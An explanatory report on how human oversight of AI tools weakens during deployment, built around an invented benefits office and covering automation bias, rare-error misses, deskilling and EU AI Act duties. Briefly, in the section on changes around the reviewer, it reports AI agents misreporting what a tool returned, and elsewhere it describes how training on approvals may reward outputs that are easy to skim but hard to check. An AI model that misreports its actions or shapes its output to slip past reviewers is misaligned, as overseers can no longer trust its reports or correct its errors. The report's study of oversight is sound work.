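# Reassessing human oversight during an AI project

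## What is a human-in-the-loop arrangement, and what makes it adequate?

A human-in-the-loop arrangement consists of the people who check, approve or stop what an AI system does, and the rules, tools and working conditions they depend on. Organisations that use AI for consequential work usually have one. The arrangement can weaken even if the system stays the same, and it can become inadequate when the system changes, so an organisation has reason to reassess it during a project as well as before launch.

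In an invented example, a benefits office uses an AI tool that reads each claim for housing support, compares the documents with the rules, and recommends payment or refusal. A caseworker opens the recommendation, looks at the claim, and approves or changes the result. The caseworker is a reviewer, a person who checks the system's outputs and can change or stop them. The company that built and sold the tool is the provider, and the office, which uses it under its own authority, is the deployer (both terms come from EU law). From time to time, someone has to examine whether the caseworkers' checking still works. That examination is a reassessment, and whoever carries it out is the assessor.

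Having a caseworker in the process shows very little by itself about whether oversight is adequate. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that people use "human in the loop" to imply safety without examining what a given decision requires of the human or what the human achieves.

### Oversight levels and project stages

The office can choose among three levels of human oversight. A reviewer in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. A reviewer on the loop watches while the system acts by default, and steps in when something looks wrong. People over the loop set the system's objectives and check samples and totals afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a typical weakness in each level. Approving every case is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when volume rises.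 Watching for exceptions depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing totals works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. The same work recommends mixing the levels according to the stakes, so the office might have caseworkers approve every large award and every decision about a vulnerable claimant, and only sample the rest.

According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), the first two levels differ in kind. A person in the loop must contribute before the process can produce a decision, whereas a person on the loop can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A caseworker is in the loop if the benefits tool waits for a click, and on the loop if it pays after an hour unless the caseworker objects. A single software setting separates the two arrangements, but a caseworker's absence makes claims pile up in the first and lets unchecked decisions go out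 in the second.

Baum and Laux add that a compulsory sign-off remains a gate even if the person gives it mechanically, but that clicking "approve" without judgment is not oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this view. A caseworker who approves claims and is also supposed to catch the tool's errors therefore has one job inside the process and another outside it.

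The names of the levels vary. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which follows EU terms from 2019, keeps "human-on-the-loop" for low-risk systems and adds "human-in-command" for people who hold ultimate authority over a system. A human-in-the-loop arrangement, in the broad sense, can operate at any of these levels.

The level that suits the office and the errors that matter most depend on the project's stage. At the design stage, the office decides what the tool may recommend and which mistakes a person must be able to catch. During development, the provider builds and tests the tool, including the screen on which caseworkers will see its recommendations. In a pilot, caseworkers try it on a limited number of claims. At deployment, the office starts using it for the full caseload. During operation, the tool stays in daily use while the provider updates it and the office changes its rules and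 staffing. At retirement, the office withdraws the tool and hands the work to people or a replacement system.

This division is a simplification. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends human involvement across a similar life cycle, from requirements and design to operations and governance. Baum and Laux point out that the deployer's own cycle of design, use and inspection takes place within what the provider regards as one long period of operation. The office may therefore redesign its checking several times while the provider still considers the project to be in the operation stage.

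Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said in-the-loop control is the current default, and many expected a move to looser, on-the-loop control. One, discussing the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and gradually take them out as confidence in the system grew. If the benefits office's pilot went well with a caseworker approving each claim, that would be weak evidence of how well oversight would work with the same caseworker watching a stream of automatic payments.

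### What oversight consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds if harms become less likely and less severe.

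The word "deliberate" excludes luck, so a caseworker who happens to spot an odd refusal is not evidence of oversight unless the office assigned that task and prepared the caseworker for it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways of reducing harm. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they find inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. In what the framework calls synergy, people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that the joint result is better than either people or the system would achieve alone. An office that promises its claimants synergy has much more to prove than one that promises only a handover.

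The framework grew out of a seminar in summer 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that the participants, who came from computing, psychology, philosophy and law, expected oversight to become effective only through continuous revision of its design. They treated training and organisational conditions as enabling oversight rather than as part of it. These conclusions are a synthesis of expert opinion. Gaube and colleagues filled in a template based on the framework for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. This tested whether the template was usable, but not whether oversight designed with it catches more errors.

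Their framework divides oversight into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm.
- Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the AI system, the task, the people or the organisation to prevent future harm.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

In the hiring example, a hiring manager checks whether the AI's score is usable for an individual applicant, since poor audio can cause errors in the transcript the score is based on. A technician monitors the scores of whole groups, and a compliance officer decides whether a reported problem counts as unfairness. The benefits office could divide the work similarly among a caseworker, an analyst who tracks refusal rates, and a legal officer.

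Reassessment belongs in the systemic and compliance layers. The systemic layer already handles changes to people and organisation, and a caseworker halfway through a queue of claims is badly placed to judge whether their own attention has slipped. Baum and Laux add that frontline staff who both run a process and oversee it have less critical distance. An independent overseer in an outer layer can make up for some of that loss, though they do not think this removes the tension between the two roles. Extra layers can also blur responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles in the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

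### What reviewers need in order to notice and to act

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a reviewer gathers cues that something is wrong until the evidence warrants stepping in. For this to succeed, three preconditions must hold:

- The information must be available. If the tool has misread a claimant's income, the caseworker needs the payslip as well as the tool's total, and needs it before the decision takes effect.
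- The reviewer must detect it. A mismatch between two figures does little good if it sits among forty other fields on a crowded screen.
- The reviewer must interpret it correctly. The caseworker has to recognise that a one-off back payment is not regular income, and that the mismatch therefore points to a wrong refusal.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives a similar example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It argues that a welfare tool should alert a human operator when income records conflict with declared income. But it warns against assuming that systems will do so, because many cannot reliably detect cases they are unable to handle.

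To intervene, a reviewer must be able to act, which in the framework covers authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with colleagues. There must also be a feasible action, meaning one that addresses the risk at hand without too much effort, expense or delay.

These preconditions build on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The last two are easy to forget. A caseworker may know the rules and have every permission, and still fail because the work is dull and their mind wanders, or because the office rewards speed. The paper also warns of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work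 or a procedure in which the reviewer's objections are ignored by default.

Organisations tend to describe their reviewers by their skill, training, time and authority, each of which affects both parts of the task. EU law requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority.

| | Noticing the error | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Knows the benefit rules well enough to recognise a wrong result | Knows what the right decision would be |
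| Training | Has practised on the tool's known failures | Knows when to override, escalate or halt, and how |
| Time | Can open the documents and compare them | Can enter the change before the letter or payment goes out |
| Authority | Has access to the claimant's file | May override without penalty |

Sterz and colleagues expect training to help with all four of their conditions, while subject expertise mainly improves knowledge and sometimes the power to act. Time pressure damages both. More of one resource will not always make up for a lack of another. For example, more training will not let the caseworker read a payslip that they cannot open.

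Two preconditions also lie partly outside the four headings. Whether information is available depends heavily on the tool and its screen, and willingness depends on incentives, so an assessor who examined only the staff could miss the cause of a failure. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska similarly argues that research on welfare caseworkers has concentrated on their cognitive limits and neglected the context in which they supervise automated decisions.

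### A working test of adequacy

In short, an arrangement is adequate if reviewers can notice the errors that matter at this stage, are able to act on them, and do so in time.

The phrase "the errors that matter at this stage" makes the test depend on risk. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They call an overseer effective if the overseer is effective enough for the context, but they don't specify how much is enough. Baum and Laux also see no ground truth for "safe enough". The office therefore has to decide which errors matter most (wrongful refusals, say, ahead of small overpayments) and what share of them it can tolerate missing.

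Noticing an error requires all three monitoring preconditions, and the error can get through if any one of them fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that the caseworker has the necessary document for 90% of wrong recommendations, spots the discrepancy in 80% of those, understands it correctly in 80% of what remains, and then corrects the decision in time in 90% of those cases. The catch rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 52%. Nearly half the errors therefore reach the claimant, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time.

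What counts as "in time" depends on when an output takes effect. Baum and Laux observe that a review in batches can still affect individual decisions if it happens before the organisation releases the results. A weekly audit of the logs can only improve later decisions. In an over-the-loop arrangement, where nobody intends to stop single outputs, acting in time has to mean changing the system before the accumulated harm exceeds what the office was prepared to accept.

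An AI tool may be unfit for use even when the human oversight is adequate and reviewers do excellent work catching its many errors. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS treats a system's frequent need for human correction as a sign of deficient design, and advises against putting such a system into production until it is fixed.

### How an arrangement passes on paper and fails

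Suppose that at launch each caseworker in the benefits office handled 40 claims in a 400-minute working day, which allowed ten minutes per claim. A year later each handles 120 claims a day, which allows three minutes and twenty seconds. The arrangement still looks adequate on paper. Every decision carries the name of the caseworker who approved it, all the caseworkers have completed the training course, the procedure allows them to override the tool, and the screen has a button for doing so.

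In the meantime the provider has updated the tool, which now counts one-off back payments as monthly income and recommends refusal. The screen shows the tool's income total, but the payslips are in another system and take five minutes to open and compare. The training course predates the update, a risk the EDPS checklist addresses by advising organisations to re-evaluate the oversight protocol whenever the system changes. A caseworker who suspects an error needs a supervisor's countersignature, but the refusal letters go out the same evening, usually before the supervisor reaches the queue.

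For wrongful refusals, this arrangement fails every part of the test. Most caseworkers don't have time to notice the error, those who notice it cannot correct it alone, and the correction comes too late. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, would make this worse, but the arrangement would fail even if staff were perfectly sceptical. Neither more time nor more authority would be enough alone. If caseworkers had ten minutes for each claim again, they could find the error but would still have to wait for the countersignature. They would seldom find anything to override if they had full authority but no extra time.

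Public bodies have had similar problems with human oversight. The EDPS describes a risk assessment tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. This evidence comes from observers' accounts of how officers behaved and does not include a count of the errors they missed. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, the external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. *When is a decision automated* notes that governments defend such tools by pointing out that the tool does not make the final decision. The system in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, over which the government resigned in 2021, did not make the decision either, but people still suffered serious harm.

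## Why does oversight that worked at launch stop working?

A launch review usually measures reviewers under favourable conditions. The reviewers have recently done the work by hand, they are still suspicious of the tool because it is new, and their training matches the current version. These conditions lapse in daily operation, some over months and others overnight, and the benefits office's records may not show the change.

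### A good record makes people check less

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or may follow a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, reports that professional pilots did both in classic flight-simulator studies. Error rates reached about 55% in scenarios where the pilots could have checked information that exposed the mistake.

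Some of this bias is present on the first day, and it grows because checking a reliable tool seldom turns up errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One had examined the system's work closely at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some interviewees deliberately checked low-stakes work less, which can be a sensible use of time. Several others did not realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, in one case a citation to an article that did not exist.

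The same team then ran a controlled study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps with little direction. The agent sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the faults behind visible failures but often missed the silent defects, often while highly confident. From logs and eye-tracking, the researchers found that some participants ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence on screen and misread it. A caseworker's sincere report of careful checking is therefore weak evidence that the checking works. The experiment compared kinds of error but did not follow people over months of use, so it provides little evidence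 about how fast the habit of checking fades.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that the researchers had planted. We can't tell from that figure alone whether they missed the rest because they trusted the AI or because proofreading is hard.

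### Long watches and rare errors

People who monitor a display for an occasional signal get worse at detecting it the longer they watch and the rarer it becomes. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this pattern, called the vigilance decrement, as well documented. In the psychology experiments on it, the signal is brief, so an observer whose attention drifts for a moment misses it. Screening an X-ray is different, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, because the image stays in view until the expert chooses to move on.

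Both situations occur in human oversight. A caseworker on the loop, watching automatic payments, is much like a participant in the vigilance experiments, while one in the loop, approving each claim, is more like the X-ray reader. The experiments on rare targets show that the second caseworker is also prone to the problem, even though nothing disappears from the screen.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for targets and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for driving hazards, items in baggage and signs of disease in medical images.

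Laboratory volunteers have little reason to care about a missed target, so evidence from a working clinic is more telling. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of cancers in the workload rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, where the share of cancers was 50%, and missed 12% of the same cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the later session.

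The two conditions differed in more than rarity, since one was real work and the other was an obvious experiment. The researchers also could not control who saw which case in the clinic, so they had to treat the whole practice as one observer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health depends on it. That seems right, but fatigue and interruptions in a busy clinic could explain part of the gap.

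When targets are rare, skilled people can miss ones they are able to see. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they require before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity (a standardised difference of 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37). Rarity did shift the criterion by 1.80 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", so people needed more evidence to report a target. They may also stop searching sooner.

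This shift is partly reasonable for a reviewer. If nearly every recommendation is correct, a slight oddity in a claim usually has an innocent explanation, and querying every one would waste a lot of a caseworker's time. But the habit of letting oddities pass also extends to the few that matter.

There are other explanations for why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) instead argues that people respond faster when targets are rare and make hasty errors, which they can correct if the task allows it. An office whose caseworkers can reopen a claim before the letter goes out may therefore miss fewer errors than the laboratory figures suggest.

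The pooled estimate is probably too high as well. Smaller studies in the meta-analysis reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. They also found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right, and few caseworkers get such prompt feedback. Still, the radiologists in the clinic missed 30% of cancers without getting that feedback on the ones they missed. An experiment with medical images, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no effect of rarity, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

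Expertise gives little protection. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the same weakness in trained staff, and professional status made no reliable difference in the meta-analysis. All of these experiments involve visual search, and none tested people checking an AI tool's reading of a benefit claim. The mechanism plausibly applies to caseworkers too, since they also have to decide how much evidence justifies an objection, but the percentages can't be assumed to apply.

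### Why a more accurate model can lower the catch rate

When a provider improves its tool, reviewers see fewer errors. If they respond as the radiologists did, they will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. This can happen even if the reviewers' skill, training and time stay the same.

That does not necessarily make claimants worse off. The number of errors that get through is the number the tool makes multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. Suppose the tool makes 100 errors in every 1,000 claims and caseworkers miss 12% of them, so that 12 get through. An update cuts the errors to 10, and caseworkers now miss 30%. Only three get through. (The claim numbers are invented. The miss rates are the ones from the mammography study, where the change in rarity was larger, so they illustrate the direction and not the likely size.)

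The total can conceal a rise in one kind of error. Suppose that five of the original 100 errors were wrongful refusals caused by misread back payments, and that the update fixed none of them. The number of these refusals reaching claimants would rise from 0.6 to 1.5 per 1,000 claims, even though the tool made only a tenth as many errors overall. Greater accuracy therefore damages oversight most when the improvement misses the errors that people were there to catch.

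Some evidence suggests that people adjust to how often each kind of target appears, not just to how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A caseworker who still sees plenty of trivial mistakes may therefore be poorly prepared for an unusual one.

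A reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to errors will also check less as the tool improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets out the calculation for someone checking a company's financial statement. Each look-up takes 3 minutes, checking every line takes 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes 10 hours (600 minutes). A full check saves time on average only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the statements contain an error. The paper's experiment used an AI model as the reviewer, so it is not direct evidence about people. The model checked more when told that errors were more common, though not in the way the paper's theory predicted. But the calculation shows why an instruction to "stay vigilant" may have little effect on busy staff whose tool is right 99% of the time.

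Adding reviewers in response can make oversight worse. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven judgments missed even more. Arithmetic explains why the majority did worse. If each of three people independently catches an error with probability *p*, a majority catches it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. With *p* at 40%, the majority catches only 35%.

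If any one reviewer can instead stop the decision, three independent reviewers who each catch 40% of errors would together catch 78%. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because colleagues who work through the same queue come to share expectations and tend to miss the same things.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. They kept cancerous cells at 20% of the real workload and changed only their share of the practice images that came with feedback. Raising that share to 50% led people to miss fewer cancerous cells in the real workload. Reviewers' expectations therefore affect how many errors they miss, even when the actual error rate stays the same.

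### Does using AI wear away skill?

A reviewer can pay full attention and still fail to recognize a wrong answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Bainbridge argued that automating the routine part of a job leaves people to supervise and to take over when something goes wrong. Those tasks require skill and a good grasp of the situation, which people get from doing the routine part. Better automation therefore gives operators less practice and leaves them less prepared to take over.

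Hardly anyone had measured this for medical AI until Budzyń and colleagues published a study of Polish endoscopists in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. The endoscopists perform colonoscopies, in which they look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the video image. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for 19 experienced endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648).

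Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop of 6.0 percentage points in the detection rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5, and the drop remained after adjustment for other factors (odds ratio 0.69). Bias is harder to exclude, because the study did not assign doctors or patients at random and had no comparison group that never received the AI. The season, a longer trend or a change in the patients could have contributed. Patients examined without the AI after it became available may have differed from those examined before. If they were at lower risk, the detection rate would have fallen even without any loss of skill.

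A larger trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
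|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting point. Individually, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations during the measured period, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline could be a temporary dependence that fades once people work unaided again. That would be reassuring for a hospital that withdraws its system, but much less so for the benefits office, where caseworkers use the tool every day and have to work without it only when it occasionally fails.

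The Norwegian result is also imprecise. For the experienced group, the interval around the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds roughly to a fall from 28% to 23%, so the result doesn't rule out a loss about as large as the one reported from Poland. Some inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

Two further studies give some evidence against general skill loss. Pedersen and colleagues report that Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years after AI was introduced and found that their detection without it held steady, though the doctors may also have been gaining experience during that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI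 later performed better on their own. With six people, differences in talent or teaching could easily produce this result.

Outside endoscopy, the evidence is thinner. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything, but this is a self-report. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but this measures brain activity during a task, not a lasting inability to spot mistakes.

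Even the colonoscopy studies measured only how well doctors find growths without AI, and did not test whether doctors could catch the AI's own errors. The two skills are related, since a doctor who would not find a polyp unaided is unlikely to notice that the AI has missed it. But a doctor might lose some skill at searching and still be able to dismiss a false alarm. An organisation should conclude from this research only that skill loss within a few months is possible, not that its own reviewers will be affected.

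### Changes around the reviewer

Oversight can also fail because the reviewer's job has changed, even if their attention and skill have not. This claim rests more on reasoning than on experiments.

A model update can make staff training obsolete by changing which mistakes the tool makes. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues, which found that efforts to improve agents' "reasoning" increased tool hallucination, in which an agent invents a tool or misreports what one returned. An update can therefore improve a tool overall while making some errors more common. The old training can then do harm. In the benefits office, a caseworker who learned to distrust the old tool's rent figures will keep checking rent after an update has fixed it, leaving less attention for the income totals, where the new errors are.

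Oversight can also weaken as caseloads rise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which AI systems produce more than their overseers can examine. Repeated requests for approval tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and they may then disengage altogether. This can start long before they miss a failure. The paper is an analytical framework and does not measure where saturation begins. In an office that adds claims a few at a time, there may be no single day on which the work becomes impossible.

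Staff turnover changes what a team knows even if every post stays filled. At launch, all the caseworkers had decided claims by hand. Three years later, half may have learned the job by reviewing the tool's recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the skills they would need to judge its output. The small study of endoscopy trainees suggests otherwise, and neither source is conclusive for benefit claims. Either way, turnover removes the people whose performance the launch review measured.

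An organisation may also put the tool to a new use. If the office extends it from housing support to disability payments, a caseworker who is an expert in the first may know only a little about the second. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts are especially likely to over-rely on AI when they work slightly outside their own field, such as when an experienced software developer uses an agent in an unfamiliar programming language. This risk is easy to overlook because these people's seniority makes them look like strong reviewers.

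### Do AI agents erode the abilities that oversight needs?

Mitchell and colleagues combine many of these effects into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing AI agents is itself a cause of the decline.

The argument starts with the overseer's workload, since a person using an agent must pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe and correct. Agents produce plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. They also ask for permission so often that people get tired and approve without looking, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Because the agent is doing the work, the person also loses track of the situation and gets less practice at the task, so they become a weaker overseer as the agent takes on more.

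Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop, though they do not demonstrate it in a deployed system. Developers commonly use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder.

This position paper relies on other people's research. The evidence for automation bias is solid, but the evidence that agents overwhelm their users comes largely from self-reports and early studies of programmers. No study has yet directly tested the central claim, that months of overseeing agents reduce a person's ability to oversee them. Such a study would need to test the same reviewers on comparable errors at the start and again much later, alongside a group that had not been using agents.

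One of the three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for habits to settle. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but the Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, since its doctors showed no clear lasting loss after using AI. However, their system only marked spots on a video image, and an agent takes over much more of the job.

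A second objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that a tired person still has to evaluate the explanations, and that no interface can fix an excessive workload. In the programming experiment, people dealt well with defects that a failed check made visible, so better checks would help. But people still had to find the silent defects, which the checks did not detect.

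The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. This depends on progress that nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Those two points are enough to answer the objection for an organisation deciding what to do about its current reviewers.

The broad claim is therefore best treated as a credible warning. An organisation has reason for concern even if it doesn't accept the claim, because the misses that Evans and colleagues recorded and the silent defects in the programming study occurred without any proven loss of ability.

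### Gradual and sudden decline

The mechanisms differ in how quickly they set in, which affects how an organisation could notice them.

| Mechanism | Onset | What usually sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Gradual | A long run of correct outputs |
| Vigilance decline | Gradual, within a single shift | A long watch with little to report |
| Skill loss | Gradual, possibly within months | Little practice without the tool |
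| Rising caseload | Usually gradual | Growth in demand, or cuts in staff |
| Low-prevalence effect | Gradual or sudden | Fewer errors, or an announcement that there will be fewer |
| Staff turnover | Sudden if several people leave at once, otherwise gradual | Departures and new recruits |
| Obsolete training | Sudden | A model update or a change in the rules |
| New use of the tool | Sudden | A decision to extend it to other cases |

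The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, can set in gradually or suddenly, depending on how people learn how common errors are. A caseworker may learn this from experience over hundreds of claims. In the blood-cell experiments, researchers told participants the share of cancerous cells before each block of images, and misses rose and fell from block to block. If a provider announces a far more accurate version, its customers' caseworkers might start catching a smaller share of errors that same week, before they have seen what the new version does.

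Sudden changes leave a dated record, such as a release note or a resignation. Gradual changes often produce figures that look like improvement. If caseworkers override the tool less each month, the tool may have improved or the caseworkers may have stopped checking its output, and the override rate would fall either way. A sudden change can also start a gradual one. An update may make reviewers' training obsolete the day it is installed and also make most errors rarer, so that reviewers slowly come to expect none.

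## What do laws and standards require organisations to reassess?

The main European, British, Canadian and US rules on AI oversight don't specify how often an organisation must test its reviewers. Most require related work, such as keeping a risk analysis up to date or monitoring how the system operates. A US government memorandum comes closest to requiring reassessment of the reviewers themselves. Under it, federal agencies must assess them periodically, but each agency chooses the interval.

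Monitoring a system, updating a document and rechecking people can give different results. Suppose the benefits office's caseload triples while the tool stays the same. Monitoring would show a steady error rate for the tool, and an updated impact assessment would record the new caseload, but only testing the caseworkers would show how many of the tool's errors they now miss.

### When the EU's rules apply

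The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, binds organisations directly in every member state. Its most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, which are either AI safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems for sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act. Deciding who is eligible for public benefits is on that list, so the benefits office's tool would be high-risk.

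Having a caseworker sign off each decision probably would not change this. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), they exclude tools that only prepare information for a person, but treat a specific recommendation as playing a decisive role.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed the high-risk rules. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports, and took effect three days later. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the preamble, the delay was partly due to late technical standards.

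Systems already in use by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender's tool that launches in 2026 and never changes in this way would remain exempt. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change. The adopted text gives this date, although Mayer Brown called the timetable for public authorities unclear.

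If the benefits office launched its tool in 2026, it would therefore have until August 2030 to comply, unless a major redesign after December 2027 brought the deadline forward. A tripled caseload would not affect the deadline, because it does not change the tool's design.

### What providers must keep under review

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, with regular reviews and updates. This duty to reassess is explicit, but it applies to the risk from the system. The article does not define "regular".

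Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system where appropriate. Article 14 contains no review duty, but Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to evaluate whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements, which include Article 14.

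If an update to the benefits tool replaced the payslip on the caseworker's screen with a single income total, the provider would have to consider whether caseworkers could still oversee the tool effectively. It would not have to test the office's own caseworkers, whose workload and management it does not control.

The Omnibus loosened the rules on how providers plan this monitoring. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The Commission could use the guidance to advise providers to ask deployers for override rates, but the amended article doesn't require it.

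### What deployers must keep under review

Most of the deployer's duties are in Article 26, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces in full. Four of them bear on reassessment:

- The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions.
- It must monitor the system's operation on the basis of those instructions, and inform the provider where relevant.
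- If it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use.
- It must keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

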